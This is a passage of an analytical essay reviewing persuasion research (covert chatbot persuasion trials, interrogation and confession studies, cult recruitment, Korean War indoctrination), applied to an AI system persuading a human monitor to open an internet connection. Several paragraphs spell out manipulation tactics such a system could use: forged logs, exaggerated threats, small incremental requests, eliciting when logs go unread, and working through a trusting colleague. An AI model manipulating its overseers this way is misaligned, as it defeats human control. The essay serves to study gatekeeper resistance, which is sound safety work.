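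It is also hard to say what makes an advertisement effective. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code features such as tone, emotion, the use of facts and who delivered the message. Across the different sets of elections, these features consistently predicted success in only one of 39 comparisons. Pushier advertisements raised a candidate's ratings more in both sets of 2020 races, but they didn't reliably win more votes.

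Political professionals don't seem to know which messages will persuade people either. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict how well messages would work. The test covered 172 messages on 21 issues, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The professionals predicted no better than members of the public, and both groups did barely better than chance.

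Broockman and colleagues suggest that such poor intuitions may help explain why political persuasion often has limited effects. That possibility makes the minimal-effects findings less reassuring for a gatekeeper. Voters may have withstood persuaders who weren't very good, and the experiments can't show how they would have responded to much better ones. Campaign professionals rarely find out which of their messages worked, so they learn little from experience. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10–13% of its media budget on testing advertisements, because testing can identify persuasive ads when intuition can't. A chatbot's developer can run such tests very cheaply, although success with ordinary users may be weak evidence of success with a monitor.

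### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla compared everyday persuasion by AI with the kind that researchers usually measure. They built a chatbot with familiar features such as web search and file uploads, and sent invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The 4,423 people who enrolled spent four weeks using it to get to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks.

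In the covert group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when a topic such as jobs or taxes offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, people in one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it and it fits into many everyday conversations.

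Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote. There the covert chatbot gained 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the overt conversation gained 21 points.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade participants about basic income. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, but basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, it had not come up at all for two-thirds of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggestions for economic topics to every group's home page, but basic income still never came up for 40% of the covert group.

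Lack of exposure appears to explain only part of the roughly tenfold gap between the effects of the hidden instruction and the overt conversation. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only the people who heard the argument because of it, it moved them by about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. Exposure would then account for a factor of about two, leaving a factor of about five unexplained.

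| Comparison | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the covert group | 0.034 |
| Those who heard the covert argument | 0.07 |
| As above, with an opening in the day before the survey | 0.14 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 |

The third row suggests that people had forgotten much of what they heard. It comes from participants who, within 24 hours of the final survey, happened to have a conversation in which basic income could have come up. They weren't a random sample, and the margin of error is wide. But if the figure is roughly right, forgetting accounts for another factor of two. The covert remarks were also short. In a typical covert conversation that raised basic income, the sentences that mentioned it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt conversation.

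Concealment doesn't seem to explain why the attempt was weak. Before the main trial, Velez and colleagues paid the participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes 0.17 standard deviations further than the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and too small to detect after about nine weeks. The covert instruction therefore worked fairly well in a setting where everyone had a reason to talk about the subject.

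The overt conversation persuaded participants even though they noticed the attempt. They rated their chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than others rated the chatbot that discussed autumn, and they also found it much more biased. People can apparently recognise an attempt at persuasion and change their minds anyway, at least when nobody has warned them beforehand and they have nothing to lose by doing so.

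### Exposure and resistance

Lack of exposure and resistance both make persuasion weaker, but they affect the value of skill in different ways. Let *r* be the share of people a message reaches, and let *a*(*s*, *w*) be its average effect on the people it reaches, where *s* is the persuader's skill and *w* the listeners' wariness. The average effect on everyone is *r* × *a*(*s*, *w*), and a small improvement in skill adds

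*r* × ∂*a*/∂*s*.

When *r* is small, better persuaders gain little even with an open-minded audience. An experiment that measures only the average effect on everyone can't show whether *r* is small or listeners don't respond to skill.

The covert trial shows how exposure can hide differences in persuasive skill between models. Participants could choose between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and most never used Claude. In an earlier survey experiment with 1,000 people, an overt conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. If all of the covert trial's effect of 0.034 came from DeepSeek, and Claude had kept the same proportional lead, switching everyone to Claude would have raised the effect only to about 0.05. The researchers would have needed roughly ten times as many participants to detect that increase.

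A human monitor's job is to read what the system writes, so *r* is close to 1 and only resistance can protect her. The system can make its request without waiting for her to mention a related subject, and she can't switch to another chatbot when it starts to annoy her. The covert trial is therefore weak evidence of how she would respond to a direct request at four in the morning. The overt conversation is a closer match, although its participants weren't instructed to refuse.

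The covert result is more relevant to a slower approach, in which a system uses small remarks over many weeks to make its monitor more trusting. Such remarks had little effect in the trial, and repetition didn't clearly help. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Both numbers are small, though, and a monitor who reads a system's output all day could read more such remarks in an afternoon than these participants did in eight weeks.

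Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as a little more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders who compare its answers can detect it. Covert persuasion in messages to a monitor can be detected in the same way, provided that somebody else reads them.

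A political campaign's exposure depends largely on how much it spends. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of exposure after two survey experiments with 10,417 people. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed instructions based largely on training materials for persuasive canvassing and argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. It raised support by about 13 percentage points, as did a three-minute video of a teacher. In the other, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

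Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to engage, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they found ordinary campaigning much easier to expand, because it is easier to buy more advertising time than to find more people willing to talk to a chatbot. They used models from 2024 and 2025, so a current model might be more persuasive once a conversation begins, but that wouldn't make voters more willing to start one.

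If it costs *k* dollars to get one person to listen, and a fraction *a* of listeners change their minds, each success costs *k*/*a*. A campaign pays *k* for every voter, but when a system tries to persuade its monitor, the monitor's employer has already paid for the monitor to listen. The system can therefore make many attempts, even when *a* is very small.

### Why AI persuasion is hard to see

By late 2026, AI systems had out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but it was hard to point to an election that AI persuasion had changed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for such an effect in that year's US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly, and in key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats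 by about four points. A few campaigns also tried canvassing voters by text message with chatbots, and in one of these campaigns only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied.

The spending figures are weak evidence about persuasive skill, because using AI to produce a video doesn't make it more persuasive and a party can lose an election for many reasons. The reply rate is more informative. In the UK experiments, a conversation with an AI moved opinion by 13.9 points, and one with an unprepared crowd worker by 4.7. If only 1.7% of targeted voters reply, and their opinions move as much as those volunteers' did, the average effect across all targeted voters is about 0.24 points for the AI and 0.08 for the crowd worker, a difference too small to see in an election result.

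Tadepalli also considers foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on such operations, in 2024, described five that had used its models, none of which had reached a substantial audience. Some used the model to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because participants volunteer their attention and may not hold their views strongly. On this account, messages outside experiments may fail because people pay little attention to them or because people resist them, and we can't tell from the lack of an effect how much each contributes.

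Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, regards persuasiveness as the easy part, getting someone's attention as difficult, and changing a view they already hold as harder still. Velez and colleagues cite figures that support the point about attention. In the last week of September 2026, about six weeks before the midterms, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote.

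Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, draws a different conclusion from the same lack of visible effects. Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's, and gives real-world impressions more weight than experiments. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as skill. Linch includes getting attention and building relationships, and the lack of visible effects is fair evidence that AI systems aren't yet very good at those. It is much weaker evidence about how well they can persuade someone who is already listening, which is the ability that matters for a monitor.

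Linch also describes an exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's human users, helped by lies such as posing as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The experiment was unethical, and people who ask for counterarguments are hardly wary listeners, but the AI succeeded outside the laboratory, on a site where getting people to read its arguments was not an obstacle.

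If exposure is the main obstacle, AI persuasion should appear first where people have to read what strangers send them. Recruiters have to do this, and the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies. The maintainer whom an AI agent pressured to accept malicious code also had to review strangers' code as part of the job. The institute cautions that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is. They involve false identities as much as argument, and failed attempts may never become public.

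## Studies of police and intelligence interrogation

Many campaigns fail because people never see or hear them, but a suspect in custody has to sit and listen. Suspects are otherwise well prepared to resist. Police in the United States must warn them before questioning that anything they say can be used against them in court. A confession could send them to prison for years, and a lawyer or an accomplice may have coached them to stay silent. Suspects are probably the closest to gatekeepers of any listeners that researchers have studied in detail.

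Some wary suspects still give in to interrogators. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of Medell Banks, an American who faced several days of intense interrogation and told police that his estranged wife had given birth to a live baby and that its body lay near his home. Doctors later established that she couldn't have been pregnant, but by then Banks had been in prison for two years. False confessions played a part in about 12% of more than 3,500 known wrongful convictions in the US.

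### Two ways of interviewing

In an accusatorial interview, the officer already believes the suspect is guilty and wants a confession. The best-known version is the Reid technique, which American police learn more often than any other. The officer first judges whether the suspect is lying, partly from behaviour such as avoiding eye contact. If the officer decides the suspect is guilty, they state this as fact and suggest a sympathetic reason for the crime, such as that anyone would have snapped. The officer then cuts off denials, turns objections into reasons to confess, and holds the suspect's attention until the resistance fades. Next, the officer asks a question with two answers, such as whether the suspect planned the crime or acted on impulse. Either answer is an admission, which the officer develops into a detailed written confession.

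Psychologists divide these tactics into maximisation and minimisation. Maximisation makes the suspect's position look worse, by exaggerating the offence or claiming evidence that may not exist. Minimisation makes confessing look less serious, through sympathy, excuses and hints of leniency. The system uses something like maximisation when it tells the technician that customer records will be gone by morning, and it is minimising when it asks for only ten minutes' access.

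In an information-gathering interview, the officer wants an account that investigators can check, whether or not it includes a confession. Police in England and Wales use a version called PEACE, which they adopted after several high-profile false confessions. The letters stand for its stages. Officers plan what they need to find out, engage the suspect and explain how the interview will work, then ask open questions and let the suspect give an account without interruption. They clarify the account and challenge its contradictions, close the interview, and evaluate it afterwards. They may hold back evidence until the suspect has committed to a version of events, then reveal it gradually, starting with the weakest.

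### Students accused of cheating

Researchers seldom know which real suspects are guilty. Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, solved this by getting some students to break a rule. Each student worked on logic problems with a partner who was secretly helping the researchers. The pair had to solve some problems together and others alone. In some sessions the partner asked for help with a problem meant to be solved alone, and most students gave it.

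An experimenter who didn't know whether the student had cheated then came back to the small, windowless room. He said that the pair had given the same wrong answer and that the professor in charge was upset, might treat it as cheating, and wanted a signed admission. If the student refused to sign, the experimenter repeated the script up to three more times.

With some students he also used minimisation, offering sympathy and excuses. He offered some students a deal. If they signed, they would only have to return for another session without extra course credit. If they refused, he would call in the professor, who would decide how to handle the matter. The table gives the percentage who signed, among 296 students.

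| Tactics | Guilty students (%) | Innocent students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46 | 6 |
| Deal | 72 | 14 |
| Minimisation | 81 | 18 |
| Both | 87 | 43 |

The innocent students were the warier listeners because they knew the statement was false. Either tactic alone added 26 to 35 percentage points with guilty students but only 8 to 12 with innocent ones. Adding the other tactic gained a further 6 to 15 points with guilty students and 25 to 29 with innocent ones. A researcher who tested the tactics only separately could easily have concluded that innocence made people insensitive to them.

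This is roughly what a shifted logistic curve predicts. The two tactics together multiplied the odds of signing by about 8 for guilty students and about 12 for innocent ones. With about 37 students in each cell of the table, that difference could be due to chance, and Russano and colleagues found no significant interaction between guilt and either tactic. But if innocent students had been only a fifth as sensitive as guilty ones, like the less sensitive listener in the earlier illustrations, the two tactics would have raised their signing rate from 6% to about 9%, far below the actual 43%.

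The tactics are only a rough stand-in for persuasive skill, since the deal changed what students stood to lose. The study provides less evidence about individual talent. The six men who played the interrogator had success rates of 64% to 82% with guilty students and 17% to 25% with innocent ones. These differences between interrogators were no larger than chance would produce. But they all followed the same script, and each questioned only about 25 guilty students, so a gifted interrogator could have gone unnoticed.

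Students often didn't notice the pressure either. Those who got the deal reported no more pressure to sign than those who didn't, and minimisation raised reported pressure only among innocent students. A monitor who calls a colleague only once she feels pushed may therefore call too late.

### Later experiments on confessions

Catlin and colleagues combined 29 laboratory experiments and compared other interview methods with direct questioning, in which the interviewer simply asks whether the person did it. Accusatorial methods multiplied the odds of a false confession by about 3.0. The study's figures imply that these methods multiplied the odds of a true confession by only about 1.3. Information-gathering interviews multiplied the odds of a true confession by 2.4. They multiplied the odds of a false confession by 0.7, which is not clearly different from no effect.

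Accusatorial methods raised the odds of a confession more among innocent suspects than among guilty ones, even though the innocent had better reason to refuse. The figures for information-gathering methods are less reassuring for a gatekeeper than they look, because interviewers using those methods aren't trying to get innocent people to confess, whereas an AI system trying to get an internet connection would press for it whether or not there was an emergency.

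Many of the false-confession experiments used a method, introduced by Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel in 1996, that makes people unusually easy to persuade. Students were warned not to touch a certain key while typing on a computer. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused them of touching the key. All were innocent, but 69% signed a confession. Someone typing fast can't be sure which keys she hit, so these students may have doubted their memory, which the innocent students in the cheating experiment had no reason to do.

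Lying or bluffing about evidence tripled the odds of a false confession compared with direct questioning, according to a more detailed breakdown that Catlin and colleagues say to read cautiously. The technician is in a similar position to the person being questioned when she sees a forged log about a server she can't inspect.

The review updates a 2012 review of the same name by Meissner, Redlich and colleagues, which also covered real interrogations. In those interrogations, both methods produced more confessions than direct questioning, but nobody could tell how many were true.

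### Giving away more than one intends

Hanns Scharff questioned captured Allied airmen for the German air force in the Second World War. He noticed that prisoners tried to say little and to work out what he wanted, and that they saw no point in hiding what he already knew. He exploited the last habit by telling them, in friendly conversation, much of what he knew, so that they would assume he knew the rest. He asked few questions, made claims for them to confirm or correct, and showed no interest when they told him something new.

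Psychologists test the Scharff technique on volunteers who play an informant with knowledge of a planned attack. The informant needs help from the police but sympathises with the attackers, so he has to reveal something without revealing too much. May and Granhag (2016), in *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information*, report that in earlier experiments sources revealed more new information to Scharff-style interviewers than to interviewers who asked direct questions. Sources interviewed in the Scharff style also underestimated how much they had revealed, while those asked direct questions overestimated it.

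The gain in information is less consistent than sources' misjudgement of how much they revealed. *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique* found a gain among 90 sources, but *Eliciting information from small cells of sources* found no difference among 180 who had worked in groups of three. In *Eliciting information from human sources*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017) trained half of 64 Norwegian police officers who handle informants in the technique. The trained officers collected more new information than colleagues who used their own methods.

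In two experiments with 60 people each, May and Granhag compared an interviewer who began by telling the source what he knew with one who first announced that he already had most of the important information. Sources who heard the announcement looked harder for gaps in the interviewer's knowledge and thought he knew less. The tactic worked less well when the interviewer drew attention to it, much as the persuasion knowledge model would predict.

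The technician can't open a connection without noticing. But she could let slip that her manager once made an exception for a hospital, or that nobody reads the logs on Sundays, and either would help the system choose its next story.

### Preparing people to resist

Armed forces train soldiers to withstand questioning. The US Code of Conduct, issued in 1955 after American prisoners were indoctrinated in Korea, requires captives to give their name, rank, service number and date of birth, and to evade further questions as best they can. In *Exploring Resistance Training with Terrorists*, Kane describes resistance training as whatever an organisation teaches its members about evading or delaying questions after capture. Kane thinks rapport may be nearly impossible with someone determined not to talk.

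To test whether training to resist interrogation works, researchers would have to compare what trained and untrained captives give away, which no army can arrange in wartime. Charles Morgan and colleagues studied soldiers in mock captivity at American survival schools, but they measured stress and memory rather than how well the training protected secrets. Scharff's career suggests one weakness in the training, because he read captured training manuals and built his method around what they taught.

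In *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies*, Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues (2020) varied both the sources' preparation and the interviewer's technique in a laboratory experiment. They told half of the 120 sources to think carefully about what the interviewer already knew and to offer only that. The interviewer then used either the Scharff technique or direct questions with each source. Of the experiments described so far, this one comes closest to testing whether wariness reduces the benefit of skill.

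The advice didn't make sources better at steering towards safe material. Informed sources revealed an average of 1.62 pieces of already known information, and uninformed ones 1.65. The informed sources who faced the Scharff technique did try more ways of resisting. The two techniques appeared about equally robust to the preparation, judged by how much new information they obtained.

Since the preparation barely changed what people revealed, the experiment can't show how effective preparation would change the value of skill. Each combination had only about 30 sources, and comparing two differences takes roughly four times as many people as detecting a single difference of the same size. The sources had only read some advice, and Rantamäki and colleagues call for more thorough training. Above all, the sources were supposed to reveal something, whereas a gatekeeper can give the same refusal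 every time, which is much easier to remember under pressure than a judgement about what the other side knows.

### Interviews with terrorism suspects

The best field evidence comes from British police recordings. In *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, Alison, Alison and colleagues (2013) coded 418 video interviews (288 hours) in which 58 interrogators questioned terrorism suspects who were later convicted. They rated each interrogator on five habits borrowed from counselling, such as showing empathy, adapting to what the suspect says and respecting the suspect's freedom to choose. They also rated how interrogator and suspect behaved towards each other, for example whether the interrogator was authoritative in a constructive or a domineering way. They then measured how much useful information each interview produced, such as names, places, times and motives.

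When interrogators used the counselling habits more, suspects behaved more constructively and gave more information. Even slight hostility or clumsiness from the interrogator was associated with worse behaviour and less information from the suspect. This resembles the possibility, raised earlier, that a mediocre persuader does worse than one that simply asks.

The team later extended the work to 804 tapes of 75 suspects, according to the University of Liverpool's *Compassionate approach to interrogation more effective, study shows*. Across the team's studies, rapport has been associated with suspects giving more information and using fewer resistance tactics, such as staying silent or claiming not to remember.

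If rapport causes these changes, interviewers don't just persuade resistant people, they make them less resistant. With *p*, *s* and *w* standing for the chance of success, skill and wariness as before, the full return to skill is

d*p*/d*s* = ∂*p*/∂*s* + (∂*p*/∂*w*) × (d*w*/d*s*).

The first term is the gain from skill when wariness stays fixed. In the second, ∂*p*/∂*w* is negative, so this term adds to the gain if skill lowers wariness and subtracts from it if skill raises wariness. The quiz takers who caught Claude in a lie seem to have become warier of a more skilled persuader, while the terrorism suspects apparently became less wary. Resistant suspects have more wariness to lose, so skill that lowers wariness could help more with them than with willing ones.

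The main results from the recordings don't show whether the value of rapport depends on how resistant a suspect is, because they pool all the suspects. *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield* found that rapport also went with more information in police phone calls with informants, who are far more willing to talk, but it used a different coding scheme, so the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable. May and Granhag mention a laboratory experiment in which the Scharff technique did better with sources who varied in cooperation, but they don't say whether its advantage was larger with the reluctant ones.

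Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because it is easier to be warm and patient with someone who is already talking. The 804 tapes contain about eleven interviews per suspect, so a few talkative or stubborn people could influence the results a lot. Every suspect in the 2013 study had been convicted, perhaps partly because of what they said, so the sample probably underrepresents people who gave nothing away. *The virtue of similarity* notes that only a handful of experiments have varied rapport with reluctant subjects.

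Studies that train officers give somewhat stronger evidence because they change what the interviewer does. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues gave American detectives a five-day course in rapport, questioning, memory techniques and the use of evidence. They compared 82 real suspect interviews from before the course with 67 from after it, and the transcript coders didn't know which were which. Detectives used more of the techniques after the course. Suspects cooperated more, disclosed more and made more admissions in interviews where detectives used the techniques more.

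That last result is again a correlation. The study had no comparison group of untrained detectives, and the average interview grew from 72 to 108 minutes, which alone could have produced more information. Several of the researchers had helped to design the course. The study also included only suspects who had waived their right to silence, which excluded the people most determined not to talk.

### Silence, lawyers and long interrogations

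An American suspect who clearly invokes the right to silence can stop the questioning, and one who asks for a lawyer can usually keep it stopped until the lawyer arrives. This protects even people who are bad at resisting persuasion, because it stops the attempts to persuade them. A monitor's right to end a conversation would work the same way. In England and Wales, suspects can have a free lawyer present, but the police may keep asking questions while they answer "no comment", and a court can sometimes hold that silence against them.

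Richard Leo studied 182 American interrogations in the 1990s and found that nearly four in five suspects waived their Miranda rights. Saul Kassin and Rebecca Norwick (2004) staged a mock theft with 72 participants, half of them innocent. When a "detective" asked them to waive their rights, 81% of the innocent agreed, compared with 36% of the guilty. The innocent agreed more often than the guilty whether the detective was neutral, sympathetic or hostile. Many of the innocent explained that they had nothing to hide.

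A gatekeeper may make a similar mistake. A technician who is sure she would never open the connection may see no harm in listening to the system, and she then depends entirely on her ability to resist. Experiments tend to miss people who end the conversation instead. In the cheating study, two students said during the interrogation that they wanted to leave. Their sessions ended at once, and the researchers excluded both from the results.

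Long interrogations seem to wear suspects down. More than nine in ten of the interrogations that Leo studied ended within two hours. In 2004, Steven Drizin and Leo published a study of 125 proven false confessions, in which the interrogations of known length averaged about 16 hours. Even a small hourly chance of giving in adds up over that many hours, and exhaustion would presumably raise it further. But the figures don't prove that length causes false confessions. Police usually stop soon after a suspect confesses, so interrogations are long partly because the suspects held out.

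*The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* describes a study by John Pearse and Gisli Gudjonsson of what overcame suspects' resistance. They divided the interviews in 18 serious criminal cases into five-minute segments and coded 39 tactics, which fell into three groups: intimidation, persistent challenges to the suspect's account, and manipulation such as playing down responsibility. Interrogators typically combined them. Because the study concentrated on disputed confessions, it can't show how often the same tactics fail.

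### Power over the suspect

Police can hold suspects in a room for hours and influence the charges against them. Some of what looks like persuasive skill in an interrogation comes from this power. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group's *HIG Research Program Bibliography 2017* (2017), from an American government body that funds interrogation research, summarises experiments by Horgan and colleagues on minimisation and maximisation. Tactics that changed what people expected to happen if they confessed affected both whether they confessed and how far a confession indicated guilt. A text-only AI cannot detain the technician or influence charges against her.

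But words alone can create expectations. Students in the cheating experiment signed because they believed the experimenter, although there was no angry professor and no punishment. The system can likewise tell the technician that she will be blamed for the lost records. With her manager not answering, she may have no quick way to check.

The students had less to lose than she does, since those offered a deal only had to attend another session if they signed. Russano and colleagues acknowledge that confession rates might be lower when the accusation and its consequences are more serious, but they expect the same psychological processes to be at work.

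## Records of cult recruitment and prison-camp indoctrination

Police interrogators usually have a few hours with a suspect. Some religious movements and prison camps have had days or months with the people they wanted to convert, and have controlled whom those people met, what they read and when they slept. If enough time and control can overcome a determined listener, their records should show it.

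### Weekends with the Unification Church

By the 1970s, many Western parents believed that Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church brainwashed its recruits, whom the press called Moonies. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested that belief by following more than a thousand people who signed up for the church's residential workshops in and around London in 1979. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011), she reports that 90% of them did not join, and that most of those who joined left voluntarily within two years.

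Sexton (1984), in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, reports that 10% of guests joined for more than a week and 4% were still full-time members after two years. About 40% of those who joined were therefore still members after two years. Another sociologist, James Beckford, estimated that about three-quarters of British recruits left within a year. These figures are hard to reconcile unless Beckford also counted people who stayed for only a few days.

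In a 1980 study, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter got similar results from 104 guests at American workshops. About 71% left after the first weekend, and nine eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker ties to people outside the church than those who stayed for most of the course and then left.

Barker also compared joiners with other workshop guests and with young people who had never attended. The most suggestible guests tended not to join, or to leave soon afterwards, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the workshops overpowered weak-willed people. In *The Unification Church*, Barker (2018) describes the Western converts as disproportionately young, well educated and middle class, and thinks the church's religious teaching may have helped attract most of them.

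### From joining rates to skill

Nearly everyone in these studies turned the church down, so it is tempting to conclude that even expert persuaders do badly against ordinary resistance. But the guests weren't especially resistant. In a survey of just over a thousand Americans in the late 1970s, only 3% hadn't heard of Moon and only 1% admired him. The really wary people were presumably the ones who refused the invitation, and they don't appear in the figures. (Some guests, particularly in California, didn't know at first who was inviting them.)

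A few individuals did attend as opponents. One critic, who loathed the church's politics and had studied its doctrine beforehand, took an intensive course at its seminary in New York State. After two days, the critic was seriously doubting their own beliefs. Barker lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and never joined. Two anecdotes can't show how often wary attendees are persuaded, but the first suggests that knowing the arguments in advance isn't always enough to resist them.

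The studies didn't measure the recruiters' skill either. The camp at Boonville in northern California had a reputation for being much more systematic and effective than the British workshops. Comparing the two with similar guests might have shown how much difference better recruiters make, but nobody seems to have done so. Even a thousand guests would barely have been enough. If one team had converted 12% of 500 people and another 8% of a different 500, the first would have converted 50% more people, but the difference would only just have been statistically significant by the usual test.

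Whether 4% is a failure depends on what the persuader needs. A recruiter who has to convert one particular person will fail 24 times in 25. A recruiter who can try many guests has an even chance of gaining a lasting convert by the seventeenth, according to the repeated-attempts formula given earlier. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, estimates that the church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West at any time, but that 30,000 or more may have passed through during the 1970s. A system that has to persuade the one technician guarding the internet connection is in the first recruiter's position. A system that talks to thousands of technicians would be closer to the church's position, although the church's guests had volunteered for a weekend of lectures and the technicians wouldn't have.

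### Friends and relatives

In the early 1960s, John Lofland and Rodney Stark watched one of the first American groups of Moon's followers try to recruit members. Its leader, Young Oon Kim, had little success with public lectures and publicity. The people who converted were mostly friends, neighbours or relatives of existing members, or had become close to members before they accepted the teaching. Lofland and Stark's model of conversion, published in 1965, therefore includes strong bonds with members, weak bonds with outsiders and intensive contact, as well as a personal crisis and a habit of looking for religious answers.

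Stark and William Bainbridge later found an example in the records of Mormon missionaries in Washington State. When missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, about 0.1% of the contacts ended in conversion. The rate was 7–8% when a Mormon friend or relative gave them the person's name, 34% when the friend arranged the appointment, and 50% when the meeting took place in the friend's home.

The odds of success rise about a thousandfold from the first of these figures to the last, though the missionaries had the same training and the same message. In the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's odds of changing an opponent's mind were at most about three times those of the human persuaders. The missionary comparison overstates the effect of friendship, because people invite friends who already seem interested, and someone who agrees to meet missionaries in a Mormon home is already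 inclined to agree. But even if selection explains nearly all of the increase and friendship accounts for only a factor of ten or twenty, that would still be larger than any effect of skill in the experiments described so far.

A system that has no friends in common with the technician would have to form its own bond with her or get a colleague to vouch for it. Using the colleague is probably easier, because he may have no rule against doing the system a favour, and a request through him wouldn't look like the attempt she was told to expect.

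### American prisoners in Korea

Communist forces captured about 7,000 Americans during the Korean War, and more than a third died in captivity. About 4,400 came home, but 21 refused to return in 1953. Their refusal did much to convince the American public that China had a technique for remaking minds.

The 21 prisoners who refused to go home were about one in 210 survivors. Some of them may have feared punishment for informing on other prisoners, and most later left China. Refusal is also a poor measure of persuasion in general. In United Nations camps, more than 14,000 of about 21,000 Chinese prisoners refused to return to China, after anti-communist prisoners had used violence and threats to keep others from going back.

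Schein (1960), in *Brainwashing*, draws on interviews with returning American prisoners and concludes that there was virtually no ideological conversion among them. They did collaborate with their Chinese captors by signing peace petitions, praising them on the radio and making false confessions about germ warfare. Julius Segal, who studied the army's returning prisoners, judged that 15% had cooperated unduly, while 95% fell short of the strictest standard, which required a prisoner to actively resist the enemy and its propaganda.

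So the same persuaders succeeded with anywhere from 0.5% to 95% of the same prisoners, depending on what counts as success. For a gatekeeper, the collaboration figures are the relevant ones, because the system succeeds if she opens a connection, whatever she believes afterwards.

Eloquence probably had little to do with most of that collaboration. The camp authorities controlled food, medicine and mail, and Schein attributes most of the collaboration to the need to survive physically and psychologically. Biderman (1957), in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions*, sorts the methods used to make captured airmen comply into eight types, including isolation, exhaustion, threats, occasional favours and the enforcement of trivial demands. A text-only AI can use very few of these, although it could contribute to exhaustion by messaging all night.

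The camps also separated men from their leaders and used informers to make them distrust each other. Schein's *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) describes the programme as intensive indoctrination combined with sophisticated ways of breaking up the prisoners' social structure. A prisoner who can't trust the other prisoners has nobody to ask whether, for example, signing a petition is a bad idea.

One method needed less force. According to Global Dashboard's summary of Schein's account, the Chinese first got a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then had him write and sign a list of them, and later had him share it in a discussion group or a radio broadcast. Each step was small, and the list was in his own handwriting. Schein recalled that only a few men avoided collaboration altogether, and that most did things that seemed trivial to them. An AI system could ask the technician to agree that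 rules sometimes have exceptions, then to name a few, and bring up her list on the night of the backup. She would do better to refuse the first request, though this is hard because rules do sometimes have exceptions.

Schein attributed many of the Americans' responses to their complete lack of preparation for this kind of exploitation. The 1955 Code of Conduct was meant to correct that, but the record from Korea includes no trained group to compare with these unprepared prisoners.

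### The prison in Peking

China also imprisoned Western missionaries, businesspeople and scholars, and a few of them came out professing communist beliefs. In Schein's reconstruction, the authorities treated the prisoner as guilty from the moment of arrest but wouldn't tell him the charge. He had to work out his crime himself and then confess it sincerely. Hunger, chains, interrupted sleep and a ban on letters wore him down, and guards called him by a number.

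The guards put the prisoner in a cell with Chinese inmates who were further along in their own reform and whose progress depended on his. Day and night, for weeks or months, they rejected every account he gave of himself except that he was a criminal. When he began to see them as sincere, he also began to see his past as they did. He might decide that an innocent letter about a trip through farmland had given economic information to the enemy.

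The letter was real and only its interpretation was new, much as in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory. The usual protection in that theory is a rival who offers a more ordinary explanation, and there was none in the cell.

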